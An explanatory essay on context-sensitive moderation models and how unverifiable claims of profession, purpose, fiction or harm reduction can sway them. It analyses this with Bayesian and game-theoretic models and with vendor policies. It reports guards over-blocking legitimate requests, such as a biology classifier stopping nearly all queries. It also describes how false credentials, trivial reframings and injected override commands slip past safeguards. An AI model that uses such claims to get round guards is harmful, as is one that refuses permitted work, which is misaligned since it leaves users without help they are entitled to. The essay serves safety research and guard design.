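# Stated Intent and Persuasive Context as a Weakness of Context-Sensitive Moderation Models

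## What is a context-sensitive guard, and why does it listen to stated purpose?

A guard model is an AI model that labels a request or a response as allowed or not, separately from the assistant that answers. Companies run guards alongside their chatbots because an assistant trained to refuse dangerous requests will sometimes answer one anyway, and a second model with a narrower task can stop some of those answers. The simplest guards classify text by topic and wording. Context-sensitive guards also consider what the answer is for, who is asking, and in what setting.

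Circumstances matter because many requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A nurse and a person planning self-harm can ask the same question about a drug in the same words. Such cases are common in security work. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic counts exploit development and penetration testing (simulated attacks to find a system's weaknesses) as part of professionals' daily work, and writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorization. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), which tests office agents rather than guards, includes such cases by design. In 115 of 155 harder task pairs, the user's message is identical to the byte in the permitted and forbidden versions, and only facts outside the message determine which version is permitted.

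A guard seldom has access to such facts. It usually has a context claim instead, which is anything a user says about purpose, identity, authorization or setting that bears on whether a request is acceptable. Most of these are unverified claims, meaning that nothing supports them beyond the user's own statement. They may well be true, but an attacker can make the same claims.

### Where the guard sits and what it can do

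A guard can stand in front of the assistant and read the request, stand behind it and read the answer, or read the whole exchange. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, write the last arrangement as a function. The user's prompt is $X$, the assistant's response is $S$, and the guard $G$ returns three labels:

$$(\hat{y}_{\text{prompt}}, \hat{y}_{\text{response}}, \hat{y}_{\text{refusal}}) = G(X, S)$$

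The labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. The definition has no term for the user's job, license or history, so a profession can appear only as text in $X$.

How much a stated purpose can influence a guard depends on where the guard is placed. A guard that screens requests before they reach the assistant has to predict what the answer will contain, and it bases that prediction partly on the stated purpose. A guard that checks only the answer isn't exposed to the stated purpose, but it can assess how dangerous the actual text is. A guard that checks both has the most information, but the stated purpose can influence it too.

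Large providers place guards at more than one point. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it writes) and pause the text before it reaches the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. A fast topical classifier also scans all conversations for biology and cybersecurity and sends what it flags to a reasoning model, which can block the response.

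The guard outputs a label or a number, and ordinary software uses it to decide whether to block the content. In example code from the documentation of Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego, the policy goes into the system message and the content into the user message. The model returns a small record with a field set to 0 or 1, and the application blocks the content if the field is 1. Other guards return scores. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested one such guard, a small model called *Shieldstral*, under a policy for the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral ran once for each of ten harm labels, and a post counted as safe only if all ten scores were below 0.5.

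When a guard flags a request, the system may send it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to Fable 5, and when the biology classifier flags one, the system sends it to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. Anthropic's help pages for Opus 5 and 5.5 say that a flagged request may either go to a weaker model or be blocked outright. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar option to retry on a lower-capability model. An honest user whose request is wrongly flagged may therefore get a somewhat worse answer or no answer.

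### One question through two guards

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day before it becomes dangerous, and mentions being a nurse who is preparing advice for patients going home.

A plain classifier gives the text a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the request when $s \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator (the business or developer that deploys the model) can adjust. Developers train such a classifier on thousands of labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the examples have in common. If questions about dangerous doses came mostly from self-harm conversations in the training data, this question might score 0.7, and the software would block it at a threshold of 0.5. The words about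 nursing may lower the score slightly or not at all, depending on the contexts in which similar words appeared in training, because no written rule determines their effect.

If the nurse was honest, this block is a false positive, a legitimate request or response that the system stops. A false negative is a harmful one that gets through. Blocking that works like a keyword list produces many false positives, because patients, students and reporters also use the vocabulary of dangerous topics. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that stopped almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail and retrained it, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. So most of what the first version stopped was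 material that Anthropic was willing to allow once it had a more precise classifier. Anthropic still deliberately stops some probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, to be surer of catching the harmful ones that resemble them.

A reasoning guard is a guard model that writes out an analysis of the content and the policy before giving its verdict. If it receives the same question with a written policy that forbids help with self-harm but permits dosage information for care and safety, it identifies what the user wants and compares that with the rules. Either rule could apply to the question alone. When the user says the answer is for advising patients, the guard treats the request as care, which the policy permits, and returns the verdict "allowed".

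*LPG* (2026) makes this step a fixed stage of the procedure. Its guard must commit to a hypothesis about the user's intent before it consults the policy, and if its verdict is "unsafe", it must name the numbered rules that the content violates. *LPG* reports that deciding what the user is really asking for separately from which rule covers it is more robust than mixing the two questions. But if a false claim about purpose determines the intent hypothesis, the guard can apply every rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. A written policy may not specify how much a claim the guard can't check should count as evidence of intent.

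### How guards learn to reason, and from whose policy

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner from four existing datasets of prompts and responses that had labels but no explanations. They gave GPT-4o the prompt, the response and the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning in small steps. This produced about 127,000 samples with 460,000 steps in total. They then fine-tuned Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to produce the reasoning and the labels together.

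A further round of training concentrated on hard cases. The model answered each item several times, and an item counted as hard if some answers were right and others wrong. On those items the researchers used direct preference optimization, a method that shifts a model toward a preferred answer and away from a rejected one, with the correct answer and its reasoning as the preferred member of each pair. Items with more failures counted for more, through a weight

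$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}} - k_{\text{correct}}, \gamma)$$

where the $k$'s count wrong and right answers and Norm squeezes their difference into the range from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning by 5.74% on average in F1, a score that combines how many harmful items a guard catches with how many of its alarms are right.

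GPT-4o had the correct label before it wrote the reasons used to train GuardReasoner, so GuardReasoner learned to produce arguments that fit someone's earlier judgment of a text. If the text included a claimed profession, the label could reflect how plausible the claim looked but could hardly reflect whether it was true.

GuardReasoner learns its definition of harm during training, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy as input along with the content each time it is used. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in versions with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The company based it on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it had trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgments on policy labeling. gpt-oss-safeguard can label user messages, the assistant's answers or full chats. A gaming forum, for example, can supply a rule about posts on cheating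 and revise it the next day without retraining the model. If an operator's policy includes an exemption for clinicians or for fiction, the label depends partly on whether the user sounds like a clinician or a novelist.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still label content more accurately, and that the reasoning takes enough time and computing power that it is hard to run on everything. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes runs the check in parallel with the answer. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the accompanying technical report, describes a test that supplied several policies at once and gave credit only when the label was correct under every one. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller 43.6% and Safety Reasoner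 52.2%. This scoring is strict, but the released models got at least one policy wrong on more than half of the items. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy the model was given to interpret.

The quality of the policy also matters. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), released with a set of ready-made policies, OpenAI acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps or overly broad filtering.

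Newer guards mostly try to reduce the computation spent on reasoning. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that accepts a free-text policy, handles images as well as text, and lets the operator switch reasoning on or off. *SingGuard* (2026) has a hybrid mode in which the guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe", computes its confidence from the probabilities of those two labels, and reasons from the policy only if that confidence is below a threshold. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of policies and writes reasoning only for those it predicts to be difficult. In the last two designs, a claim about context could in principle affect both the verdict and whether the guard reasons at all.

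*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier with no reasoning performed about as well as a much larger guard that reasons. It suggests that either current benchmarks are too easy to reward reasoning or no one has ever shown that guards need it. An NVIDIA experiment points to the first explanation, at least in part. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning. On ordinary safety benchmarks the two versions scored almost the same, with an F1 of 0.841 with reasoning and 0.832 without. The gap was wider on a test whose policies override the usual rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal or film work. There the model scored 0.882 with reasoning and 0.818 without. Limiting the reasoning to a single sentence did not lower the score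 on the ordinary benchmarks, but it reduced the score on the other test to 0.837. Reasoning seems to help where the setting changes the rule, and those are the cases a context-sensitive guard is meant to handle. Whether reasoning also makes a guard harder to fool is a separate question.

### Four kinds of context claim

Human moderators considered context long before guard models did. YouTube's rules make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material, and Meta lets some posts stay up because they are newsworthy. Anthropic's list of benign cybersecurity uses similarly includes news, policy discussion, education and certification. But the precedent is weaker for a guard that screens requests to an assistant, because the text has not been written yet and the guard has only the user's statement of what it is for. A moderator reviewing a documentary can find evidence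 of its purpose in the narration and editing.

Such sentences come in four kinds, and the painkiller question can carry any of them.

A purpose claim is a statement of what the answer is for, such as a leaflet for patients. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors use such claims, and the ambiguity of biological research, to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary science.

A user may claim a personal credential, such as a pharmacist's license, or permission for a particular job, such as a client's consent to a penetration test. Someone can have one without the other, so a qualified tester who lacks the client's consent is still an intruder.

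Fictional or academic framing can present the output as a scene in a crime novel or an exam answer, but it doesn't change the information in it. A dose that would kill a character would also kill a reader, so the framing makes the output safer only to the extent that the story can leave out the exact figure.

Harm reduction differs from other stated purposes because the user admits the risky behavior. For example, a user says they already take more of a medication than the label allows and asks what dose becomes dangerous. Detecting the harmful activity doesn't settle whether the guard should allow an answer, because the user has already disclosed it and the argument for answering is that a refusal would make the harm worse.

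### False claims and injected instructions

A false context claim misstates a fact, and the guard then applies its own policy to the wrong facts. Prompt injection instead tries to make the guard apply something other than the policy the operator wrote, using commands addressed to the model or a passage that imitates its rules. Only false context is at issue here, although a single message can combine the two.

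Some guards already score part of this difference. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, assesses unsafe content and adversarial manipulation separately, so it labels a harmless request as safe but adversarial if the request comes with an order to ignore earlier instructions. A false claim to be a nurse may contain no such sign of manipulation, because it can be worded exactly like a true one. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) audits a medical assistant that answers users without a separate guard. It concludes that a filter for obvious override commands would catch the attacks that failed and miss the ordinary-looking reframings that worked.

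The standard remedy for injected commands is to rank messages by authority, with the operator's instructions above anything in the user's text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to do this, with mixed results. In one test of whether a user message could override a system message, the 20-billion-parameter version passed 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the general model it came from. That figure is only a rough indication, because OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, where it does not recommend using the guard. Even perfect ranking would not protect against false claims, because a guard that follows no instructions in the user's text still has to use that text as evidence about the user.

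## How much should a claim that cannot be checked count?

A context claim is evidence about a user only to the extent that honest users make it more often than malicious users do. In a question about dangerous doses, a mention of nursing is strong evidence if nearly every nurse who asks includes it and hardly anyone else does, but it is no evidence if everyone who wants the answer includes it. The claim's likelihood ratio is the rate at which honest users make it divided by the rate at which malicious users do. The guard can use this ratio in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to estimate the chance that the user is malicious, and then weigh that chance against the stakes.

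### From a claim to a decision

Let $\pi$ be the share of malicious people among everyone who sends a certain request. A fraction $q_h$ of the honest senders attach a certain claim to it, and so do a fraction $q_m$ of the malicious ones. Among the messages that carry the claim, the chance $p$ that the sender is malicious is

$$p = \frac{\pi q_m}{\pi q_m + (1-\pi)\, q_h}$$

The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds. With $L = q_h/q_m$ for the likelihood ratio,

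$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1}{L}$$

A claim that honest users make three times as often as malicious ones cuts the odds of malice to a third of what they were. If both groups make it equally often, the odds don't change. If malicious users make it more often, the odds rise.

To get from a probability to a decision, the guard also needs the stakes. Let $B$ be the benefit when an honest user gets the answer and $H$ the harm when a malicious user gets it. Blocking produces neither, so allowing is worth $(1-p)B - pH$ on average, and the guard should allow the request if

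$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

$H$ should include only the harm that the answer adds. An answer that gives the maximum dose printed on every package adds very little, because a malicious user can read the package. $B$ is what an honest user loses when the guard blocks them. A designer who assumes that refusals do no harm is treating $B$ as zero. The threshold is then also zero, so the guard should block anything that carries any risk. Anthropic rejects that position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants its assistant Claude to have. The document states that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe and that failing to help usually has a downside, even when the downside is worth accepting.

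Putting the two formulas together shows how strong a claim has to be before it should change a decision:

$$L > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{H}{B}$$

So how much an unverified claim should count depends on the request. The same claim can be good enough for one request and far too weak for another.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people send the same request, 200 of them (2%) are malicious, and the harm from answering one malicious user is 50 times the benefit $B$ of answering one honest user. The guard should block the bare request, because 2% is just over the threshold of $1/51$, or 1.96%. Allowing everyone would bring $9{,}800B$ of benefit and $10{,}000B$ of harm.

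Now some senders add a claim, such as that they work in a hospital. What the guard should do depends on who adds it.

| Who makes the claim | Messages with the claim | Chance of malice with the claim | Chance of malice without it | Decision on messages with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of honest, 20% of malicious senders | 5,880 honest, 40 malicious | 0.68% | 3.9% | Allow |
| 60% of honest, all malicious senders | 5,880 honest, 200 malicious | 3.3% | 0% | Block |
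| Everyone | 9,800 honest, 200 malicious | 2% | No such messages | Block |

When 60% of honest and 20% of malicious senders make the claim, crediting it is clearly right, because the benefit is $5{,}880B$ and the harm is $2{,}000B$. Once all the malicious senders have learned to make it, the benefit is the same but the harm rises to $10{,}000B$, and a user who mentions the hospital is more likely to be malicious than the average sender. When everyone makes the claim, the share of malicious senders among those who make it returns to 2%.

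With $H = 1000B$, the threshold drops to 0.1%, and the guard should block the request in every row of the table. It should allow the request only if honest senders make the claim more than 20 times as often as malicious ones. If 60% of honest senders make the claim, for example, no more than about 3% of malicious senders could make it.

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change the result. At $H = 50B$, the bare request misses the threshold so narrowly that any claim with a likelihood ratio above 1.02 gets it through. If 1% of senders were malicious, the guard should allow the request with no claim at all. If 10% were, the hospital claim, with its ratio of 3, would lower the chance of malice only to 3.6%, and the guard should still block. A real operator doesn't know $\pi$ that precisely and can only guess at $H/B$. The direction of the changes does carry over to real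 systems, in particular how quickly a useful claim becomes useless.

The case in which every malicious sender makes the claim also can't last. All the bare requests then come from honest senders, so the guard should allow those and block the ones that mention a hospital. Malicious senders would notice and drop the claim. If honest senders keep making it 60% of the time, the situation is stable only when malicious senders make it about equally often (any rate from 58.8% to 60.8%). The chance of malice is then at or above 1.96% for both kinds of message, so the guard blocks both and no malicious sender gains by switching. This eliminates the net gain of $3{,}880B$ from taking the claim into account.

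### What no text-only guard can do

A guard with a better method of analyzing the text might improve on this, but only up to a limit that applies to every guard whose only input is text.

We can model the guard as a function $g(x)$ that gives the probability of allowing a text $x$. The guard can be a keyword list or a large reasoning model, and its decisions can be partly random. If a nurse and an attacker both send the text $x$, the guard allows each of them with probability $g(x)$, because it receives only the text. Retraining the guard or rewording its policy may change $g(x)$, but the probability will still be the same for both senders.

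Most of the time the two groups don't send exactly the same texts. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that an honest sender writes $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a malicious one does. The gap between the guard's allow rates for the two groups is

$$\sum_x P(x)g(x) - \sum_x Q(x)g(x) = \sum_x \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)g(x) \le \sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)} \big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)$$

The inequality holds because dropping the texts that malicious senders write more often removes only terms that are negative or zero, and because $g(x)$ is at most 1. Statisticians call the sum on the right the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. It is 0 when the two groups write every text equally often and 1 when their texts never overlap. A guard reaches the limit if it allows exactly the texts that honest senders write more often, but the operator may want a different guard, since this rule does not depend on $B$ and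 $H$.

In the worked example there are only two texts, the request with the claim and the request without it. When 60% of honest senders and 20% of malicious senders make the claim, the distance is 0.4. A guard that allows only requests with the claim then allows 60% of honest senders and 20% of malicious ones, a gap equal to the distance. Once malicious senders make the claim as often as honest ones, the distance is 0, and every guard allows both groups at the same rate.

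The limit also applies to reasoning guards. A guard computes its written analysis from the text, so the analysis can't contain information about the sender that the text lacks. The same is true of the *LPG* guard's hypothesis about intent. Reasoning can still bring a guard closer to the limit, perhaps much closer, because a real guard doesn't know $P$ and $Q$ and can easily miss a difference in the texts that a better reader would catch.

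Raising the limit requires more information. A guard or assistant could ask a follow-up question, for instance about how the user's ward records doses, and a real nurse might answer it differently from an impostor. The distance between real nurses' and impostors' whole conversations is at least as large as the distance between their first messages, but it may be no larger, since an attacker can have a chatbot write the nurse's answers. The alternative is verified context, which reaches the system through a channel the user cannot write to. The guard's output then depends on both the text and the verified context, so it can differ between two people who send identical text.

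### Two flip rates

Researchers can test how a real system handles context claims by adding a claim to requests it blocks and checking whether it then allows them. The true-claim flip rate, $T$, is the share of blocked legitimate requests that the system allows once a true claim is added. The false-claim flip rate, $F$, is the share of blocked harmful requests that it allows once a false claim is added. A perfect system would have $T = 1$ and $F = 0$.

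The limit rules this out wherever honest and malicious users would write the same thing. If the blocked requests and the claims have the same wording in both groups, then $T = F$. A guard can ignore all such claims, which makes both rates 0, or accept them all, which makes both 1, but it can't accept only the true ones. When the wording differs somewhat, the gap between $T$ and $F$ is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' messages after the claims are added.

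Some high test scores therefore show less than they seem to. Suppose a guard scores $T = 80\%$ and $F = 10\%$, but the legitimate requests in the test are about maximum doses while the harmful ones are about poisoning a relative without leaving traces. The guard then separates the groups by subject, and the claims may contribute nothing. Testing whether a guard can tell true claims from false ones requires matched requests, which a guard that sees only the text cannot tell apart. *DEPUTYBENCH* has 115 task pairs with identical user messages. A guard that saw only the message and always gave the same verdict on the same text would get exactly one member of each pair right.

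The flip rates also show when crediting a claim is worth it. Suppose everyone whose request the guard blocked tries again with the claim, and let $p$ be the malicious share among them. Crediting the claim gains $(1-p)TB$ and costs $pFH$, so it pays when

$$\frac{T}{F} > \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{H}{B}$$

If $T = F$, this reduces to $p < B/(B+H)$, which is the condition for allowing the bare request. So a claim that works equally well for everyone is never a good reason for a guard to reverse a correct block. If those requests should be released, the original block was a mistake.

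Neither rate covers the opposite change, where a claim gets an otherwise acceptable request blocked. The worked example shows that blocking can be the right decision when attackers favor the claim, but it also blocks the honest user who mentioned the hospital.

### When does a claim survive people who would fake it?

The worked example is based on the assumption that attackers learn. Economists have studied when a statement stays informative even though the listener knows the speaker has reasons to lie, and the answer depends mostly on how much the speaker would lose by lying.

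A user can type a false claim into a chat as easily as a true one. Crawford and Sobel introduced the model for this case, cheap talk, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, which is free to send and need not be true. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is always a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which messages reveal nothing. For a guard model, this would mean that attackers claim to be nurses as often as honest users do, the guard ignores the claim, and neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

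Whether a more informative outcome also exists depends on what the sender wants. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, summarizes why no information can get through in equilibrium if the sender strictly prefers the same action whatever the truth is. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would always choose the message that led to the preferred one. Nurses and attackers both want the guard to allow the request. If mentioning nursing works better than mentioning a term paper, everyone who understands this and is willing to lie will mention nursing.

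The exceptions in the literature don't help the guard. Some economists have shown that a sender who always wants the same thing can still communicate, as long as the receiver knows the sender's preferences exactly and the sender is indifferent between the messages. Barton shows that these outcomes generally disappear once senders' preferences differ in small ways that the receiver can't see. A slight aversion to lying, or slight concern for the receiver, restores some of these outcomes when there are only two possible states of the world, but not always when there are more. In Barton's model, those scruples matter only when the sender is otherwise indifferent, so they wouldn't change the behavior of an attacker who clearly prefers an answer to a refusal.

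A claim that cannot be checked can still be informative if the people making it strongly dislike lying, as plenty of people probably do. Someone who is idly curious about something they shouldn't do may not bother to pretend to be a nurse. Claims can therefore keep some value against casual misuse long after they have lost it against determined attackers. Cheap talk theory describes how people behave once everyone has adapted, and the people a guard faces on a given day may not have fully adapted.

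The theory does leave room for trust when the sender's interests depend on the truth. In Crawford and Sobel's original model, more information gets through the closer the two parties' preferences are. Suppose the person asking about painkillers mentions liver disease. The safe dose is then lower, so a user who made up the disease would get advice that is wrong for them. This claim affects what the answer says, whereas "I am a nurse" may also persuade the assistant to answer a question it would otherwise refuse, and only that second effect gives an attacker a reason to lie. It seems reasonable for an assistant to believe a claimed profession when choosing how technical an answer should be, and to be much more skeptical of it when deciding whether to answer at all.

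Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) deals with signals that cost something. Employers in the model can't observe how productive an applicant is, but productive people find education less costly to acquire. A degree can then tell employers something even if the applicant learned nothing useful while getting it. For a guard, let the answer be worth $V_h$ to an honest user and $V_m$ to a malicious one, and let a signal cost them $c_h$ and $c_m$. The signal separates the two if

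$$c_h < V_h \quad \text{and} \quad c_m > V_m$$

A typed claim fails because $c_m$ is close to zero. Making claims longer doesn't help much, since a language model will write a detailed professional backstory for anyone. Inconveniencing everyone can even backfire, because a nurse who wants to save two minutes will give up on a ten-minute form, while an attacker who badly wants the answer will fill it in. The signal has to be hard to produce specifically for people who are lying. Credentials are attractive for this reason, since a nurse already has them and an attacker would have to steal them.

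The prediction changes again if lying is impossible. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who can stay silent about their product but can't make false statements about it. The seller with the best product discloses its quality. Buyers then think less of everyone who stayed silent, so the next-best seller discloses too, and this continues until buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst product.

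A reliable way to verify users would therefore also affect the people who don't use it. If 60% of the honest senders in the earlier group of 10,000 verified themselves and no malicious sender could, 200 of the remaining 4,120 would be malicious, or 4.9%, up from 2%. If $H$ were $30B$, the threshold would be 3.2%, so the guard should allow the bare request before verification exists and block it afterward. The people who lose access would include students, family members caring for a patient, and nurses in countries whose registers the system can't read. Grossman's and Milgrom's argument holds fully only if everyone with good news can prove it, and many honest chatbot users couldn't.

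Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues brought this kind of reasoning to machine learning in *Strategic Classification* (2016). The designer first commits to a classifier, then people learn how it works and change their features whenever the better label is worth the effort or money. The designer should therefore pick the classifier that performs best after people have reacted, which may not be the one that performs best on existing data. When changes take effort or money, the designer can often compensate by setting a stricter cutoff, because reaching it won't be worthwhile for people who start far below it. When a change takes neither, a stricter cutoff achieves nothing, and the classifier shouldn't reward the feature.

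A guard trained on logged conversations can give an uncheckable claim too much weight once attackers adapt. If 60% of honest users in the logs mention a hospital and 20% of malicious users do, the guard learns an honest-to-malicious ratio of 3, which is accurate for the logs. After deployment, malicious users have a reason to mention hospitals, and if all of them do, the true ratio falls to 0.6. Test data drawn from the same logs won't reveal the change. Keeping the policy secret slows this shift but probably doesn't prevent it, since attackers can try different claims and see which ones work.

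### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

AI developers have had to give their systems some answer to this question without knowing the ratios. The two fullest published answers are Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell and colleagues) and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both are written for assistants, not separate guard models. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access Claude models, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement as layers of the product that are separate from the model the Spec describes.

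Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so in its constitution Askell and colleagues suggest imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be the best policy for all of them. Some tasks are dangerous enough that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the potential harm is small or the benefits are large.

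This is the calculation above without the algebra. A cutoff of one in a thousand means $H$ is about $1000B$, and a cutoff of one in a million means $H$ is about a million $B$. If a task is acceptable even when most senders are malicious, $H$ is smaller than $B$.

But the exercise has a weakness, because the range of people who send a message depends on the policy. Claude gets a figure of about 0.68% if it pictures everyone who currently mentions a hospital, but 3.3% if it pictures everyone who would mention one after learning that it works. Asking for the best overall policy arguably covers this, since a policy's effects should count when choosing it, but a model that runs through the exercise once, for one message, could easily stop at the lower figure.

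The constitution allows Claude to give more latitude to a user who asks about maximum medication doses if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while keeping in mind that people pose as professionals to get past safeguards. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as good evidence. An operator's statement that the service is for hospital staff seems to qualify, because the user didn't write it. An unsupported claim in the user's message is weaker evidence, but the example doesn't establish how much weaker.

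Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock behavior than to requests that it be more careful. Cheap talk theory supports this difference. An attacker who wants dangerous information gains nothing by pretending to need extra caution, so a guard or assistant can accept a request for caution without verifying it.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but according to its constitution, rules make more sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would create incentives for manipulation. An unverified claim attached to a high-harm request meets all three conditions. Beyond its accuracy on any single message, a firm rule discourages lying, because attackers have no reason to make false claims if no claim can unlock that category of answers.

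OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, it acknowledges that the assistant can use only what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, what will happen to the answer, or which safeguards exist elsewhere. It gives this as one reason to write specific policies. Explicit guidance makes a model's responses to similar prompts more consistent, even if the model could work out the right behavior with enough research and thought.

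Under the Model Spec, how much a claim can achieve depends on the rank of the rule it is up against. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) puts root-level rules at the top, and neither users nor developers can override them. These rules are mostly prohibitions, covering things like contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Guidelines are at the bottom, and a user can override them implicitly, through contextual cues or past conversations. A user who mentions being a nurse can thus shift the tone and technical level of an answer. A claim cannot override a root-level rule, but it can still serve as evidence about whether the rule applies, which is usually the point in dispute for dual-use requests.

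In terms of the inequality, a root-level rule treats $H/B$ as so large that no plausible likelihood ratio could be enough. This simplification is sensible for weapons capable of mass casualties, but it would be a poor one for painkiller doses, where $B$ is substantial. OpenAI separately commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own products.

The Spec also allows for facts that don't come from the user. Only OpenAI can write to the system level, which sits between the root rules and the developer's instructions, and rules there can vary with user characteristics such as age. Whether a user's age counts as verified context depends on how OpenAI learned it, since a birth date that the user typed into a form is still an unverified claim. The assistant knows even less in applications that outside developers build on OpenAI's programming interface.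 OpenAI notes that the assistant can't tell whether such an application has an end user distinct from the developer.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy fundamentally the same, with several new pages on adjusting to context without overgeneralizing from it.

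Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several considerations already settle the answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Unverifiable intent is a difficult case because the considerations conflict and the fact that would resolve the conflict is missing. Memory reduces this problem less than it appears to. An assistant that recalls months of conversations about hospital shifts has more evidence than one that sees a single sentence, and a long history is harder to fake. But if the assistant remembers only that the user once claimed to be a nurse, the claim is still unverified.

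## Do guards give honest users credit for their context?

In tests of real systems, true context often doesn't change the response, and some true claims seem to make a refusal more likely. This evidence about guards is indirect, because most of the tests use assistants or general-purpose models asked to judge safety, and the few that include dedicated guards supply context other than a user's own claim about purpose or profession.

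### How far context moves people and models

In *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), context had a large and statistically significant effect on whether crowd workers judged a request safe to answer. The benchmark pairs each harmful-looking request with one context meant to make an answer safe and another meant to make it unsafe. The contexts follow a fixed format based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, which republishes the data, there are 450 requests, 900 request-context pairs and about 21 workers per pair. The one exception is requests about crimes against children, which the benchmark deliberately labels unsafe in every context.

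Seven general-purpose models judged the same pairs, and their agreement with the human majority ranged from 78% for GPT-4o to 89% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that ignored context would give both versions of a request the same verdict, so it would get at least one wrong whenever the human majority judged the two versions differently. If that happened on a share $f$ of the 450 requests, such a judge could score at most $1 - f/2$. Matching Claude's score therefore requires using context if $f$ is above about 21%, and matching GPT-4o's does if $f$ is above about 44%. Given how strongly context affected people's judgments, the better models were probably using it.

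The errors matter more for honest users. Sun and colleagues found the most notable mismatches in commercial models when the context was safe and people thought an answer was fine. The test conditions also favored trusting the context, because the task supplied it with the request and no user had a motive to lie about it.

### Facts that call for more caution

A system might ignore what it learns about a user because it distrusts users. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) tests a type of context that distrust is a poor reason to ignore, because few people would invent details that make a refusal more likely. Its benchmark pairs ordinary requests with user profiles that make them riskier, such as a question about dangerous doses of a sleeping pill from someone with depression, or a request to buy beer from someone who is pregnant.

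The benchmark has 157 profiles and 1,507 requests that the researchers think a model should refuse given the profile. Another 429 requests, which the model should answer, come with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record. In and colleagues tested 15 assistants and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. On average, the 18 systems refused only 18.6% of the risky requests. The guards refused only 4.4% to 5.8% of them, and at most 0.3% of those that endangered the user's physical health.

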